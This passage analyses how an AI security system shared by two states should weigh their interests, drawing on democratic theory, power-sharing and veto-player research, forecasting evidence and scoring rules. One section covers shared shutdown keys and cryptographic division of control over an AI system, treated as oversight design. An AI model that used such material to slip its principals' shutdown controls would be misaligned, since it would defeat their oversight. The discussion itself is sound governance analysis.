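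Unequal stakes can also justify unequal weights. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that an equal say is especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. He thinks stakes are often roughly equal within modern states, because so much depends on their common laws, courts and schools. Two states that share only a security system have less in common. If the coastal state's economy depended on its networks and the inland state's economy hardly used any, the coastal state might reasonably ask for more weight.

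So equality allows groups to have unequal weights, but only for a reason, such as a group's size or how much it has at stake, and a mistaken forecast changes neither of these.

Weighting by population can also be harsh on a small group. At 3 to 1, the system would give the coast all the spare capacity from the first month and the inland state none, even though every citizen had equal weight.

A company has a weaker claim to equal standing than a citizen does. Giving a company's interests less weight does not insult it, although its workers and customers may have a complaint if the system neglects them as a result.

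### Members who did not choose the forecast

Officials choose a state's world-model, but the whole population loses protection if the model predicts badly. Whether this is fair depends partly on whether the population is responsible for the officials' choice. Brennan briefly discusses the Germans who voted the Nazis into power. He thinks they were not responsible for everything the government did, but were to blame for supporting it, because a reasonably well-informed person could have foreseen much of what it would do.

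By this standard, coastal voters would share some responsibility if their government had published its world-model and they had supported it despite good evidence against it. They would have little responsibility if the government had kept the model secret, as it might well with forecasts of attacks. Children would have none, and neither would people who had voted against the government because of its forecasts.

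People sometimes have to bear losses they are not to blame for. Taxpayers repay public debts that they opposed, partly because they would have shared the benefits if the borrowing had gone well. The coastal population would likewise have gained if the attacks had hit ports. This is a fair argument for making the state pay a limited sum, which it could spread across its taxpayers. It is a weaker argument for leaving a port undefended, because the people who live and work there would suffer most of the harm.

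The competence principle counts against bet-settling here. Brennan meant it to protect people from incompetent rulers. If the coastal officials chose their model carelessly, they wronged their own citizens first. Critch and Russell's rule then gives those citizens' interests less weight, so the citizens suffer again for their officials' incompetence.

A state could soften this by including its dissenters in the prior it submits. Suppose 40% of the coastal state's analysts agree with the inland state's forecasts, and the coastal state submits a mixture that gives 60% to its own world-model and 40% to the inland state's. If the states started with equal weights, the coastal state would have about 30% of the weight after three attacks on power grids, instead of less than 4%. It would still need 40% to get half of the spare capacity.

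### Brennan's reply to Estlund

Brennan denies committing the expert/boss fallacy. He claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. This is a good reply to the fallacy as Estlund states it, but Brennan still has to deal with the requirement that authority be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Reasonable people will disagree about what a voting exam should test and where the pass mark should be.

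Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that the exam would be unjust for this reason. He compares it with the voting age, which also draws a disputable line and excludes some capable teenagers. He thinks the exam would be about as unjust as the voting age, and that universal suffrage is worse, about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

The comparison assumes that an exam would produce competent decisions. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* agrees that voters should be competent, especially when the consequences are serious, but defends unrestricted suffrage because restricting it can't guarantee a competent decision. Brennan admits that a ruling party might use the exam to exclude its opponents and that nobody knows how well it would work. He suggests trying it in one American state first.

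His reply is less convincing when there are only two principals. A country of millions that excludes voters who fail an exam still has millions of others, many of whom will share the excluded voters' interests. If the security system excludes the coastal state, only the inland state remains, so denying authority to the worse forecaster gives it to the better one, and Estlund can again ask what makes that state boss. The system would avoid this problem if it discounted the coastal state's forecasts but gave its interests the same weight as before.

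Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, thinks Estlund's argument doesn't rule out every kind of epistocracy, but gives a different reason why experts need not have more authority. The available options may depend on who decides, so non-experts choosing imperfectly from good options might do better than experts choosing the best of poor ones. If the coastal state will share data about its networks only while it has a substantial say, the system might defend both states better with equal weights than with the better forecaster in charge.

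### Whose interests matter more

Mill comes closest to saying that superior people's interests should count for more. He wrote that there are people "whose opinion, and even whose wish" deserves more consideration than other people's. But he meant people of better character as well as greater intelligence, and a forecasting record is no evidence of good character, since a ruthless state may predict attacks very well.

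The other defenders of competence do not go even that far. Brennan would stop some people from voting, but he thinks they still have a right to competent government. Hanson's successful bettors win money but get no extra votes on values. Nitzan and Paroush assume that everyone wants the same thing. On this point none of them disagrees with Christiano, who would give people an equal say partly so that they can see that their interests count equally. The inland state's forecasting record is a good reason to believe it about where the next attack will land, but its claim to the coastal state's share of the defences would have to rest on the contract.

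## The case for guaranteed shares and vetoes

Political scientists who study divided countries would advise the two states against a contract that lets either one lose its share. In their view, groups that distrust each other will share power only if each has a secure place. A *consociational democracy* shares office among its groups, divides posts in proportion, lets each group run its own affairs and gives each a veto. The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart brought the term into wide use in the late 1960s. Under such an agreement, a state that misread its enemy would lose arguments about where the next attack will land, but it would keep its defences.

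### Lijphart's four elements

Lijphart's lecture *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (1998) lists eleven power-sharing agreements, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994. Political leaders made most of them at times of violence or great tension, and all followed the same general pattern. The table pairs the pattern's four elements with rules that the two states could write to copy them.

| Element | In a divided country | In the shared security system |
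|---|---|---|
| Grand coalition | All the important rival groups sit in the government | Both states sit on the board that instructs the system, whatever their forecasting records |
| Proportionality | Groups get seats and public posts in proportion to their size | The states get spare capacity in proportion to their populations |
| Autonomy | Each group runs as many of its own affairs as possible | Each state alone decides how the system treats networks that only it uses |
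| Mutual veto | A minority can block decisions on the most vital matters | The system needs both states' consent to share a state's data, disconnect its networks or change these rules |

Lijphart's rule guarantees each group a proportional share of what is allocated. Proportional weights determine only how much a group's interests count in the calculation, so the group may still lose every time. If the coast has three times as many people as the inland state, weights of 3 to 1 give the coast all the spare capacity, while shares of 3 to 1 give the inland state the capacity in one month out of four.

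Autonomy also goes further than Critch and Russell's rule, which lets the coastal state decide how to use the idle hour only because the inland state has no use for it. If the inland state valued that hour a twentieth as much as the coastal state did, weights of 27 to 1 in the inland state's favor would give it the hour under their rule. Under autonomy, the coastal state would keep it.

The grand coalition and the veto work only if the principals keep taking part after they sign, so the states could not get these protections by adjusting the weights. They would need a board, a procedure and some way to make the system obey both.

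### Who would want a guarantee

Lijphart thinks power-sharing was the most rational choice for leaders facing civil strife, and his main evidence is that they kept reinventing it. Only the South Africans used an earlier agreement as a model. The Colombians who made peace in 1958 knew nothing of the Dutch settlement of 1917 or the Lebanese pact of 1943. The economist Arthur Lewis, who had advised West African governments, worked out much the same scheme in 1965 by asking what would have saved democracy there. Lijphart lists Lewis's proposals as broad coalitions, proportional elections and group autonomy, but no veto.

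A list of agreements doesn't show how often leaders refuse to make one. In *Ethnic Power Sharing*, Horowitz (2014) looked at 78 countries that had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010, all in regions where such conflict tends to be worst. Only about 20 adopted any power-sharing in central government, and only nine of those arrangements lasted more than five years. One reason, according to Horowitz, is that majorities want majority rule and minorities want protection from it, so a majority accepts guarantees only while it is weak.

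Critch and Russell's principals both expect to end up as the majority. The coastal state is almost certain that its weight will grow, so it would expect a guarantee for the inland state to reduce its own influence and a guarantee for itself to be unnecessary. Two ideal reasoners with strong, opposite beliefs would therefore reject Lijphart's terms for much the same reason that strong majorities do.

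Guarantees appeal to groups that can imagine losing. Horowitz gives the example of Nigeria in 1978, after pogroms, a civil war and years of dictatorship, when no group knew which would be the next victim. The Nigerians agreed that a winning presidential candidate must have support spread across two thirds of the country's states. The coastal state might have a similar fear even if it trusted its own forecasts completely, because good forecasts would not stop a dishonest inland state from tampering with the attack logs or finding a way to turn the system against the ports.

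A state can also show the other side something about its intentions by granting a guarantee. Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, explains that leaders who agree to share power give up the hope of ruling alone and risk being accused of selling out. Leaders who planned to cheat would be less willing to do this, so doing it makes their promises more believable. If the inland state gave the coast a veto while expecting to win every bet, the coast would have some reason to believe that its partner wanted a joint defence and not a takeover.

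### Evidence from divided countries

Most published research on power-sharing is favourable. *What Do We Know about Power Sharing after 50 Years?* (Farag, Jung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 373 articles published between 1969 and 2018. Of these, 229 reported positive effects, such as more stable peace or democracy, while 45 reported negative effects, 19 mixed effects and 78 no effects. But 245 of the articles were single-case studies and 81 dealt with Northern Ireland, so the tally counts some countries many times. It measures what scholars concluded, which is a rough guide to how often power-sharing works.

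Comparisons of peace agreements also support guaranteed shares, at least for civil wars. Hoddie reports research, much of it his own with Caroline Hartzell, on agreements since the Second World War that shared political, military, territorial or economic power. Peace tended to last longer when an agreement included more of these four kinds. One explanation is that if one promise is broken, the others still offer some protection. In a group of 16 agreements that promised to share military power, the parties fully kept that promise in only half.

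Other researchers doubt that sharing office keeps the peace. Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, distinguish arrangements that share posts among leaders from those that constrain what a government can do to ordinary people, such as civil liberties and independent courts. In their global data, only the constraints reduced civil war. If the same holds here, the coastal state should care less about its seat on the board than about a rule that the system may never attack or spy on either partner's networks.

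Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, found that formal rules reduce ethnic conflict mostly by getting leaders to share power in practice. A shared AI system might have an advantage over a government here, because a minister can ignore a quota, but a system that works as designed will give the inland state its month of capacity without relying on anyone's goodwill. This advantage doesn't extend to the board, where people would still have to cooperate.

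All this evidence is about groups within one country, often armed and recently at war. Like those groups, the two states distrust each other and depend on something they own jointly. But each state already has its own government and could leave without redrawing a border. The research therefore gives more support to the claim that secure shares can calm a frightened partner than to any prediction about how long two states would keep such a deal.

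### Guarantees for named groups or for any group with support

An agreement has to specify who gets the guarantees. The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary call an arrangement *corporate* if it reserves places for named groups, and *liberal* if it gives places to whichever groups win enough support. The 1995 peace agreement in Bosnia is corporate because it created a three-member presidency with one seat each for the Bosniaks, the Serbs and the Croats. As Hoddie recounts, this barred Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, from standing for office, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the exclusion was discriminatory. Stojanovic (2018) surveyed the legal position of these "others", the people who belong to none of the named groups, in six corporate systems.

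A contract that names the coastal and inland states would be corporate too. An island territory that came to rely on the system later would have no claim to a share, however many people lived there. A liberal contract might give a seat and a proportional share to any body that a tenth of the system's users chose to represent them. Citizens suffer for forecasts their officials made, and bet-settling makes this worse, but a liberal contract would help. Coastal citizens who blamed their government for misreading the enemy could move their support to another representative, and the government would lose its seat while the ports kept their protection.

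A group is less secure when its place depends on winning support, as under liberal power-sharing, than when the constitution names it, as under corporate power-sharing. *Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons* (Juon 2023) argues that the corporate form does the most to relieve minorities' grievances, although it also makes groups pay more attention to how they compare with one another. But *The Two Faces of Power-Sharing* (Juon and Bochsler 2022) found that only the liberal form benefits democracy. *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations* disputes the common preference for the liberal form and argues that scholars have exaggerated the drawbacks of the corporate one. *Iraq's Constitution of 2005* attributes some of that country's turmoil to power-sharing that was both liberal and temporary.

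Whether to name the parties in a guarantee depends on what the guarantee is for. Two states that fear each other will probably insist on being named in the contract, and naming them causes few problems at first because both are easy to identify. For an assistant that serves hundreds of shifting teams in a company, a fixed list would soon be out of date.

### What a veto can stop

Tsebelis (1995) offers a theory of the fourth element in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, which defines a *veto player* as an individual or collective actor that must agree before policy can change. Only outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo can replace it. Tsebelis calls the set of these outcomes the *winset* and treats its size as a measure of how easily policy can change.

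Suppose a third, mountainous state joins the security system, and the partners have to decide how closely the system inspects private network traffic, on a scale from 0 (no inspection) to 10 (full inspection). The inland state's ideal is 2, the mountain state's is 5 and the coastal state's is 9. The system is now set at 6. Of any two settings, each state prefers the one closer to its ideal.

| State | Ideal setting | Distance from 6 | Settings it prefers to 6 |
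|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | 2 | 4 | Anything below 6 |
| Mountain | 5 | 1 | Between 4 and 6 |
| Coastal | 9 | 3 | Anything above 6 |

If all three states have vetoes, the winset is empty, because the coastal state wants a higher setting and the other two want a lower one, so the setting stays at 6. If the coastal state has no veto, the other two can agree on anything between 4 and 6, all of which is further from what the coastal state wants than the present setting. They might settle on 5, the mountain state's ideal, or the inland state might make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just above 4.

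Tsebelis proved that the winset, the set of options every veto player prefers to the status quo, never grows when a veto player is added or when one moves directly away from another. If the status quo were 6 and the only vetoes belonged to states with ideals at 5 and 5.5, they could agree on any setting between 5 and 6. If the second state's ideal moved to 7, they could not agree on any change.

A veto protects a group only from changes to the status quo, so its value depends on the starting point. If the setting had been 10, all three states would have wanted to lower it, and they could have agreed on anything between 8 and 10. But no setting between 2 and 9 can change while the inland and coastal states both have vetoes. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) doesn't treat stability as good or bad in itself, because people who like the status quo like stability and people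 who dislike it want change. For the three states, negotiating the system's initial settings therefore matters as much as negotiating the vetoes.

A veto player is a little more flexible when it is a divided body, such as a parliament. For a body that votes by majority on two or more issues at once, Tsebelis uses the *yolk*. With two issues, this is the smallest circle that touches every line that has a majority of members on or to each side of it. If the yolk has radius r and the status quo is a distance d from its centre, the body can accept only outcomes within d + 2r of that centre. A single decision-maker has a yolk of radius zero and accepts only outcomes closer than d. A coastal government whose ministries disagreed might therefore let through small changes that a united one would block.

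### Vetoes that make no difference

Under Tsebelis's *absorption rule*, nothing would change if the mountain state lost its veto while the other two kept theirs. A state gains from a change in the setting if its ideal lies on the new setting's side of the midpoint between 6 and the new setting. If the inland state at 2 and the coastal state at 9 are both on that side, so is the mountain state, whose ideal is between theirs. The mountain state will therefore accept every change that the other two accept, so its veto adds nothing to theirs.

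The rule also holds with several issues, where the midpoint becomes a line or plane separating those who gain from those who lose. If the other players are all on one side, any player whose ideal lies within the area they span is on that side too. Counting vetoes is therefore a poor way to judge how hard a system is to change, since ten partners with similar aims may block fewer changes than two with opposite aims.

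An absorbed veto can still be worth having as insurance. If the coastal state later lost its veto, the mountain state's veto would stop the setting from falling below 4. Without either veto, the inland state would be the only remaining veto player and could move the setting to 2. If the mountain state gave up its veto because it never used it, it would be relying on the coastal state to keep its own.

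### How a veto differs from a weight

Critch and Russell's system would optimise the inspection setting along with everything else. Suppose each state's loss is the square of the distance between the setting and that state's ideal. The best setting is then the average of the three ideals, weighted by influence. With equal weights, this is (2 + 5 + 9)/3, or about 5.3. If the coastal state forecasts badly and its weight falls to 1/11, with 5/11 for each of the others, the best setting is 4. If its weight falls to almost nothing, the best setting is close to 3.5.

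Each missed forecast therefore costs the coast a little more. A veto, by contrast, is something a state either has or doesn't have. The coast can miss a hundred forecasts without the setting moving from 6, but if the contract cancels its veto after the next miss, the other states can move the setting to almost 4 at once. This makes the veto a clumsy penalty for bad forecasting and a good protection against it. (A gradual loss of weight can also have sudden effects, as when the coastal state's first missed forecast cost it all the spare capacity.)

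A large enough weight would let the coast pull the setting up toward 9, while a veto alone would only let it stop things from getting worse.

If both states had a veto over each month's spare capacity, there would be no bet. Suppose the contract requires the system to split the capacity evenly whenever a state objects. After the first attack on a power grid, the system proposes giving everything to the inland state, the coastal state objects, and each scores 6. Both states would foresee this, so neither could expect the 7.5 that made the bet attractive.

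The fallback matters a great deal. If the capacity stayed idle whenever a state objected, the coast would lose nothing by objecting, since it was going to get nothing anyway, while the inland state would lose 10. The coast could then demand half the capacity or more in exchange for its consent.

### Deadlock

Because vetoes make policy hard to change, they also make mistakes hard to correct. Horowitz argues that consociations often deadlock over the questions they were set up to settle. In 2014 he judged the stalemate severe in Belgium and Bosnia and milder in Northern Ireland and Burundi. Majorities grow restless, but minorities keep a bargain they may not like because they fear the alternatives more. Writers have often wanted a way to end these arrangements once tensions ease, but Horowitz complains that "no one has yet specified the location of the exit". The Netherlands and Austria did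 return to ordinary majority rule. He thinks this happened because religion and class came to matter less to voters, and he doubts that countries divided by ethnicity can count on a similar change.

Lijphart answers the charge that power-sharing is slow by arguing that the damage from slowness should show up in economic growth, inflation, unemployment and public order. He found no significant difference overall between consensus and majoritarian democracies. This is useful evidence about coalition government, but it addresses only part of the objection, because the features he uses to identify consensus democracies include coalition or minority cabinets, proportional elections and several parties, but not a mutual veto.

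Groups with vetoes sometimes agree to give them up. Tsebelis describes how any government in the European Community could in practice block Community laws until the Single European Act, signed in the 1980s, introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the governments completed the single market within five years. They probably agreed to the change because their vetoes were holding up a project they all wanted. Partners who disagree about the project itself have less reason to give up their vetoes.

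A veto over routine decisions would work poorly for a security system, because an attacker can change tactics faster than two governments can negotiate. Lijphart's formula limits the veto to the most vital matters. The two states could follow it by letting the system run day to day and requiring both signatures for a short list of actions, but they would then disagree about what belongs on the list. If each state could decide for itself what was vital, the coast could call the monthly split vital whenever it was losing.

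A veto for each state is also hard to reconcile with the argument for equal standing. *Safeguarding Democracy* notes that group autonomy and vetoes may make some people's votes worth more than others'. With 3 million people inland and 9 million on the coast, equal vetoes give each inland citizen three times a coastal citizen's share of a veto. A defender can reply that the smaller group needs the veto because the larger one could otherwise outvote it every time.

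### Rewarding compromise instead

Horowitz would rather give politicians a reason to be moderate than give groups a veto. His approach, *centripetalism*, uses electoral rules that make leaders seek votes outside their own group, such as the Nigerian rule on presidential candidates. In Malaysia before independence, the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes to fend off a rival, so Malay and Chinese politicians compromised on ethnic questions to win elections together.

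The states could apply this to their AI system by having citizens elect the board and requiring every winner to get at least a quarter of the vote in each state. A candidate who promised to leave the other state's networks undefended would lose. The rule wouldn't guarantee either state's share, but it would change who gets to argue about the shares. It needs a joint electorate, which two sovereign states are unlikely to create. The departments of one company could create one more easily.

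Horowitz admits that majorities dislike the limits in his centripetal approach as much as consociational ones, and can weaken them more easily. The Malay parties gradually redrew constituencies in favour of Malay voters, and after riots in 1969 a new generation of leaders changed the terms of the coalition. A group that already expects to lose influence would take a risk by accepting incentives in place of a veto.

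### Dividing power instead of sharing it

Roeder and Rothchild, in *Sustainable Peace*, object that power-sharing helps secure a settlement in the short term but does serious harm in the long term. According to Hoddie's account of their argument, a guaranteed share of power gives each group's leaders the means to press for more. They can demand more authority, or move from speeches to boycotts and protests. Guarantees also make a person's access to power depend on belonging to a recognised group, so people have little to gain from building an identity that spans those groups.

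Their alternative is *power-dividing*, which resembles the United States constitution. It bars the government from deciding the most divisive subjects, much as Congress may not favour one religion over another. It spreads the remaining decisions over many bodies that different majorities elect, so that no single group controls them all. Roeder also cites India, which made it harder for movements based on religion to stay united by drawing its states along linguistic lines.

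A power-dividing contract would ban the security system from some actions, such as inspecting either state's government messages, and would split the rest of its work among several smaller systems with separate boards. The ban would protect a losing state however low its weight fell, and it fits the finding by Gates and colleagues that constraints on government keep the peace. The separate boards would help less when there are only two states. Power-dividing relies on groups that are in the majority on one question and the minority on another, but here the same two states would face each other on every board.

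Hoddie doubts power-dividing mainly because no country has adopted it after a civil war. People who have just been fighting want a definite share of power, and are reluctant to rely on competition among shifting majorities for their safety. He also warns that a new constitution's checks may fail, as in Russia, where the legislature was supposed to restrain the president but ended up with little power.

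Consociationalists answer the charge that they freeze identities by saying that the divisions come first and the guarantees respond to them. The encyclopedia entry *Democracy, Consociational* describes them as realists who think that national, ethnic, linguistic and religious identities are usually lasting once formed, though not permanent or desirable. This answer is more convincing for peoples with a long history of conflict than for the partners in an AI system. Some of those partners may be companies or agencies that would merge or disappear within a decade if a contract didn't give them a reason to stay separate.

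### Sharing control of the off switch

Critch and Krueger come closest to proposing a veto for AI systems. They suggest giving each stakeholder control over some aspect of a system's execution, so that it keeps running only while they all endorse it. They compare this to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate if one member objects strongly enough. Teams work better when nobody wants to leave, and one person's strong objection may signal a problem the whole company would face.

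The comparison suggests two limits on the veto. In the hiring committee, only a strong objection can block a candidate, whereas a shutdown key works even for a trivial complaint. Rejecting a candidate also usually does little harm, because the company can interview another, while stopping a system that guards power grids may do serious harm.

Two developers could also exchange control over separate systems. In Critch and Krueger's example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over how Alpha uses the technology, and gets similar control over Beta's use in return. This exchange may reassure them more than a promise would.

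The stakeholders could share control through cryptography. If they fear that someone might hack a purely digital safeguard, they could instead divide the trained system into parts and each keep one. Critch and Krueger distinguish both approaches from existing *federated learning* methods, in which many participants help train a system but none has any special power to stop it.

The warning about too frequent shutdowns applies most where stakeholders disagree about whether the system is working correctly. The number of key-holders also makes a large difference. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wanting to stop the system in any month, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop it, the system runs through 81% of months with two holders but only 59% with five. If all of them must agree, two holders stop it in 1% of months, and five almost never stop it, even when one of them is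 right to be alarmed.

In practice the doubts would not be independent. A real fault might alarm everyone at once, but a shift in weights would alarm mainly the loser. A coastal state that still expects attacks on ports would think a system was broken if it spent all its spare capacity inland. Critch and Krueger suggest that better ways of explaining a system's behaviour and settling factual disagreements could prevent some needless shutdowns. These would help if the state had misunderstood the system, but not if it had correctly understood that the system now worked mainly for its neighbour.

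Because someone might abuse a shutdown key, Critch and Krueger see a general case against building systems whose sudden failure would cause widespread harm. If such a system exists anyway, giving stakeholders equal keys does not protect them equally. A state with good defences of its own can stop the joint system and remain fairly safe, so its threats to do so are believable. If the coastal state had let its own defences lapse because it trusted the shared ones, it could hardly use its veto without endangering itself.

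## What a forecasting record measures

Basing a group's influence on its forecasting accuracy makes sense only if its record shows how well it understands the world. A record also depends on luck, and with only two principals, luck can keep the worse forecaster ahead for a long time.

### How often the worse forecaster is ahead

Take the earlier case of an event with a 60% chance, which one group always puts at 60% and another at 50%. If they start with equal weights and the event happens k times out of n, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's is

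1.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose one group correctly gives each of 25 independent events a 60% chance, while another gives each a 50% chance. We can compare their records by dividing the probability the first group gave to the actual outcomes by the probability the second group gave. This ratio is above 1, which puts the accurate group ahead, only if more than about 55% of the events happen. The ratio is 1.10 if 14 events happen and 0.74 if 13 do, so the accurate group needs at least 14 to be ahead. By the binomial formula, there is about a 27% chance that 13 or fewer happen and the accurate group has the worse record. The same calculation works for longer records.

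| Events | Occurrences the accurate group needs | Chance that it is behind |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 27% |
| 100 | 56 | 18% |
| 300 | 166 | 4% |

If the rival said 55% instead of 50%, the accurate group would still be behind about 30% of the time after 100 events.

The group that was right all along can also lose much of its weight through bad luck. There is about a 3% chance that the event happens 50 times or fewer out of 100, which would leave that group with 12% of the weight or less.

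A group whose forecasts are exactly right has some protection. On average, an event leaves the rival's weight relative to that group's unchanged, because 0.6 × (0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × (0.5/0.4) = 1. A standard result about fair games then implies that the rival has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting 20 times the accurate group's weight. But Alice stops getting any cake when Bob has twice her weight, and the same result guarantees only that the chance of this is at most 1 in 2. A group whose forecasts are merely closer to the truth than its rival's doesn't have even this guarantee.

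### What forecasting tournaments found

The best evidence that forecasting skill exists comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. One question asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device during a specific three-month period.

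Accuracy was not mostly luck. People who did well on some questions tended to do well on the rest, and forecasters' scores had a consistency of 0.88 on a scale where luck alone would give about 0 and perfect consistency would give 1. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, on average, for the rest of the tournament.

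Volunteers' accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with their accuracy in the next, according to figures from Tetlock's book cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. About 70% of the "superforecasters", the top 2%, kept that status from one year to the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row, although regression to the mean should have pulled them toward the average.

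*Human judgement forecasting tournaments* found minimal correlation between people's scores in the two rounds of a small tournament for public health practitioners in England. Only nine people took part in both rounds, so this is weak evidence against stable skill, but it shows that a handful of records may reveal little. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that reliable scores can take 100 or more questions and several months.

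The comparison of the best and worst forecasters after 25 questions is consistent with the 27% chance of error after 25 events. Those volunteers came from the two ends of a large field, and averaging across 100 people removes most of the luck that affects any one of them. Two states that share a security system might be much closer in skill, and there is no large group to average across.

The tournament also measured a different skill from the one that Critch and Russell's rule rewards. Volunteers could revise a forecast until the question closed, and those who revised more often tended to do better. The rule keeps scoring the prior that a state held when it signed, so a state that improves its intelligence service the following year gets no credit for what the service learns.

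Both kinds of record also cover only the near future. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 109 days on average, and Tetlock found in earlier research that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead. A state's success at predicting this month's attacks is therefore weak evidence that it understands how the next decade will go, which may matter more to the partners.

### Who decides which events count

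The tournament's volunteers could choose which questions to answer, so they could improve their average scores by choosing easy ones. Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Critch and Russell's rule doesn't have this problem because it scores every principal on everything the system observes, though somebody has to decide what the system observes.

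Suppose the coastal state is better at predicting ransomware and the inland state is better at predicting phishing. For each event, the better state gives the true probability, 60%, and the other gives 50%. If the system logs 100 events of each kind, the states' advantages cancel out on average. If it logs 100 phishing events but only 20 ransomware events, the inland state typically ends up with about five times the coastal state's weight, even though neither state is the better forecaster overall. Nobody has falsified anything, and the imbalance may exist only because an engineer found phishing easier to log.

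The states could negotiate over sensors before signing, and each could take them into account when deciding whether the deal was worthwhile. Later changes are harder to guard against. A system that uses its spare capacity inland may also put most of its new sensors there, and so record more of the events that the inland state understands best.

### What money can buy

Critch raised the problem of unequal resources when he and Filan discussed the stock market. He asked what happens if 1% of people acquire the means to make the best predictions about where resources will go, and profit so much that they end up controlling most resources. He saw an advantage in rewarding prediction, since it encourages people and institutions to get better at it. But the market also leaves out people who have no powerful institution to help with their financial decisions. He still would not have abolished the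 market, which he thought did some good.

The tournament offers some support for his concern. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, whose members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. Being in a team correlated with accuracy at 0.30, compared with 0.22 each for intelligence and political knowledge. An hour of training in reasoning about probabilities also helped. So a good record partly reflects the conditions people work in, and a poor group might forecast much better with the same help.

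For two states, the inequality would matter most on the day they sign, because a state with satellites and a large intelligence service can submit a better prior. Money it earns afterward cannot improve that prior, which limits the kind of feedback Critch described. If the contract let states submit new forecasts every year, the feedback could begin. The state with more weight would be better protected, so its economy might suffer less damage and it could spend more on forecasting the next year's attacks.

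Critch's remedy was to share information. He pointed out that a system should generally leave people's preferences as they are, but people can change each other's beliefs by sharing what they know. Whoever knew more at first might get a small benefit, or a chance to sell the information. However, under a rule that rewards the better predictor, a state that shares its intelligence before signing gives up an advantage. It would want something in return, and other states could compensate it with money without leaving any ports undefended.

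### Why forecasters might lie

The tournament used the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

The Brier score is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that people get the best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose you think an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives you an expected score of 0.42, while reporting either 50% or 90% gives you 0.50 (lower is better). In general, reporting r when you believe p worsens your expected score by 2(r − p)². If the penalty were the unsquared gap between your forecast and the outcome, your best report would be 100%.

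A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if forecasters care about nothing except their score. The tournament came close to meeting this condition, because its volunteers had little to gain by misleading anyone about topics such as North Korea. It paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, and listed the best forecasters on a public leaderboard.

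The coastal state has much more at stake. Suppose the system guards ports whenever the coastal state says that a port attack is more likely than a grid attack, and the state pays a fine of $10 million times its Brier score. The state thinks the chance of a port attack is 40%, but it wants its ports guarded for other reasons. Reporting 60% adds 0.08 to its expected score and $800,000 to its expected fine. The state will lie if having its ports guarded is worth more to it than that.

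Critch and Russell's rule multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. This amounts to adding logarithms, and the logarithm of that probability is also a strictly proper score. But Alice and Bob want cake, and more weight helps them only when it changes how much they get. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and must rely on the beliefs they report. Alice, who is confident that the cake is red, could say that red and green are equally likely. If it is red, her weight becomes 0.5 to Bob's 0.1 and she gets all of it, just as she would have by reporting her real belief. If it is green, the weights are 0.5 to 0.9, which is close enough for the robot to cut the cake in half, so she gets more than if she had been honest.

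Bob can do the same. The table values each outcome by what each of them really believes.

| Alice's report | Bob's report | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (90% red) | Honest (10% red) | 27 | 27 |
| Says 50% | Honest | 29 | 18 |
| Honest | Says 50% | 18 | 29 |
| Says 50% | Says 50% | 20 | 20 |

Each principal does better by lying about its priors, whatever the other does. If both lie, they get the even split they could have had without any bet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that the principals already know each other's priors, so the dilemma doesn't arise. If two governments are secretive, a cautious-looking world-model from one of them might be its real view or a bluff.

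### Forecasts that come true because someone acts on them

A state with a stake in the outcome might also affect the outcome. It could do this deliberately, for example by leaving a port open to attack so that its forecast of a port attack comes true. But forecasts can change events without any dishonesty. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict (*Performative Prediction*, 2020).

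Performative predictions can be self-negating. If the system expects attacks on power grids and guards the grids heavily, attackers may switch to ports. The inland state's forecasts would then start to fail, and the coastal state would regain weight. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports that many real cases are. Self-fulfilling predictions could keep a leading group in the lead.

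Suppose the inland state predicts that the coast's port trade will decline. The system works mainly for the inland state and sees little reason to protect a declining industry, so it leaves the ports unguarded. Shipping companies go elsewhere, and the prediction comes true. Suppose also that trade has a 90% chance of falling if the ports are unguarded and a 20% chance if they are guarded, and that the system guards them only when it puts the chance of a fall below 50%. Forecasts of 90% and 20% would then both be exactly right, because each leads the system to make the choice that produces the forecast probability.

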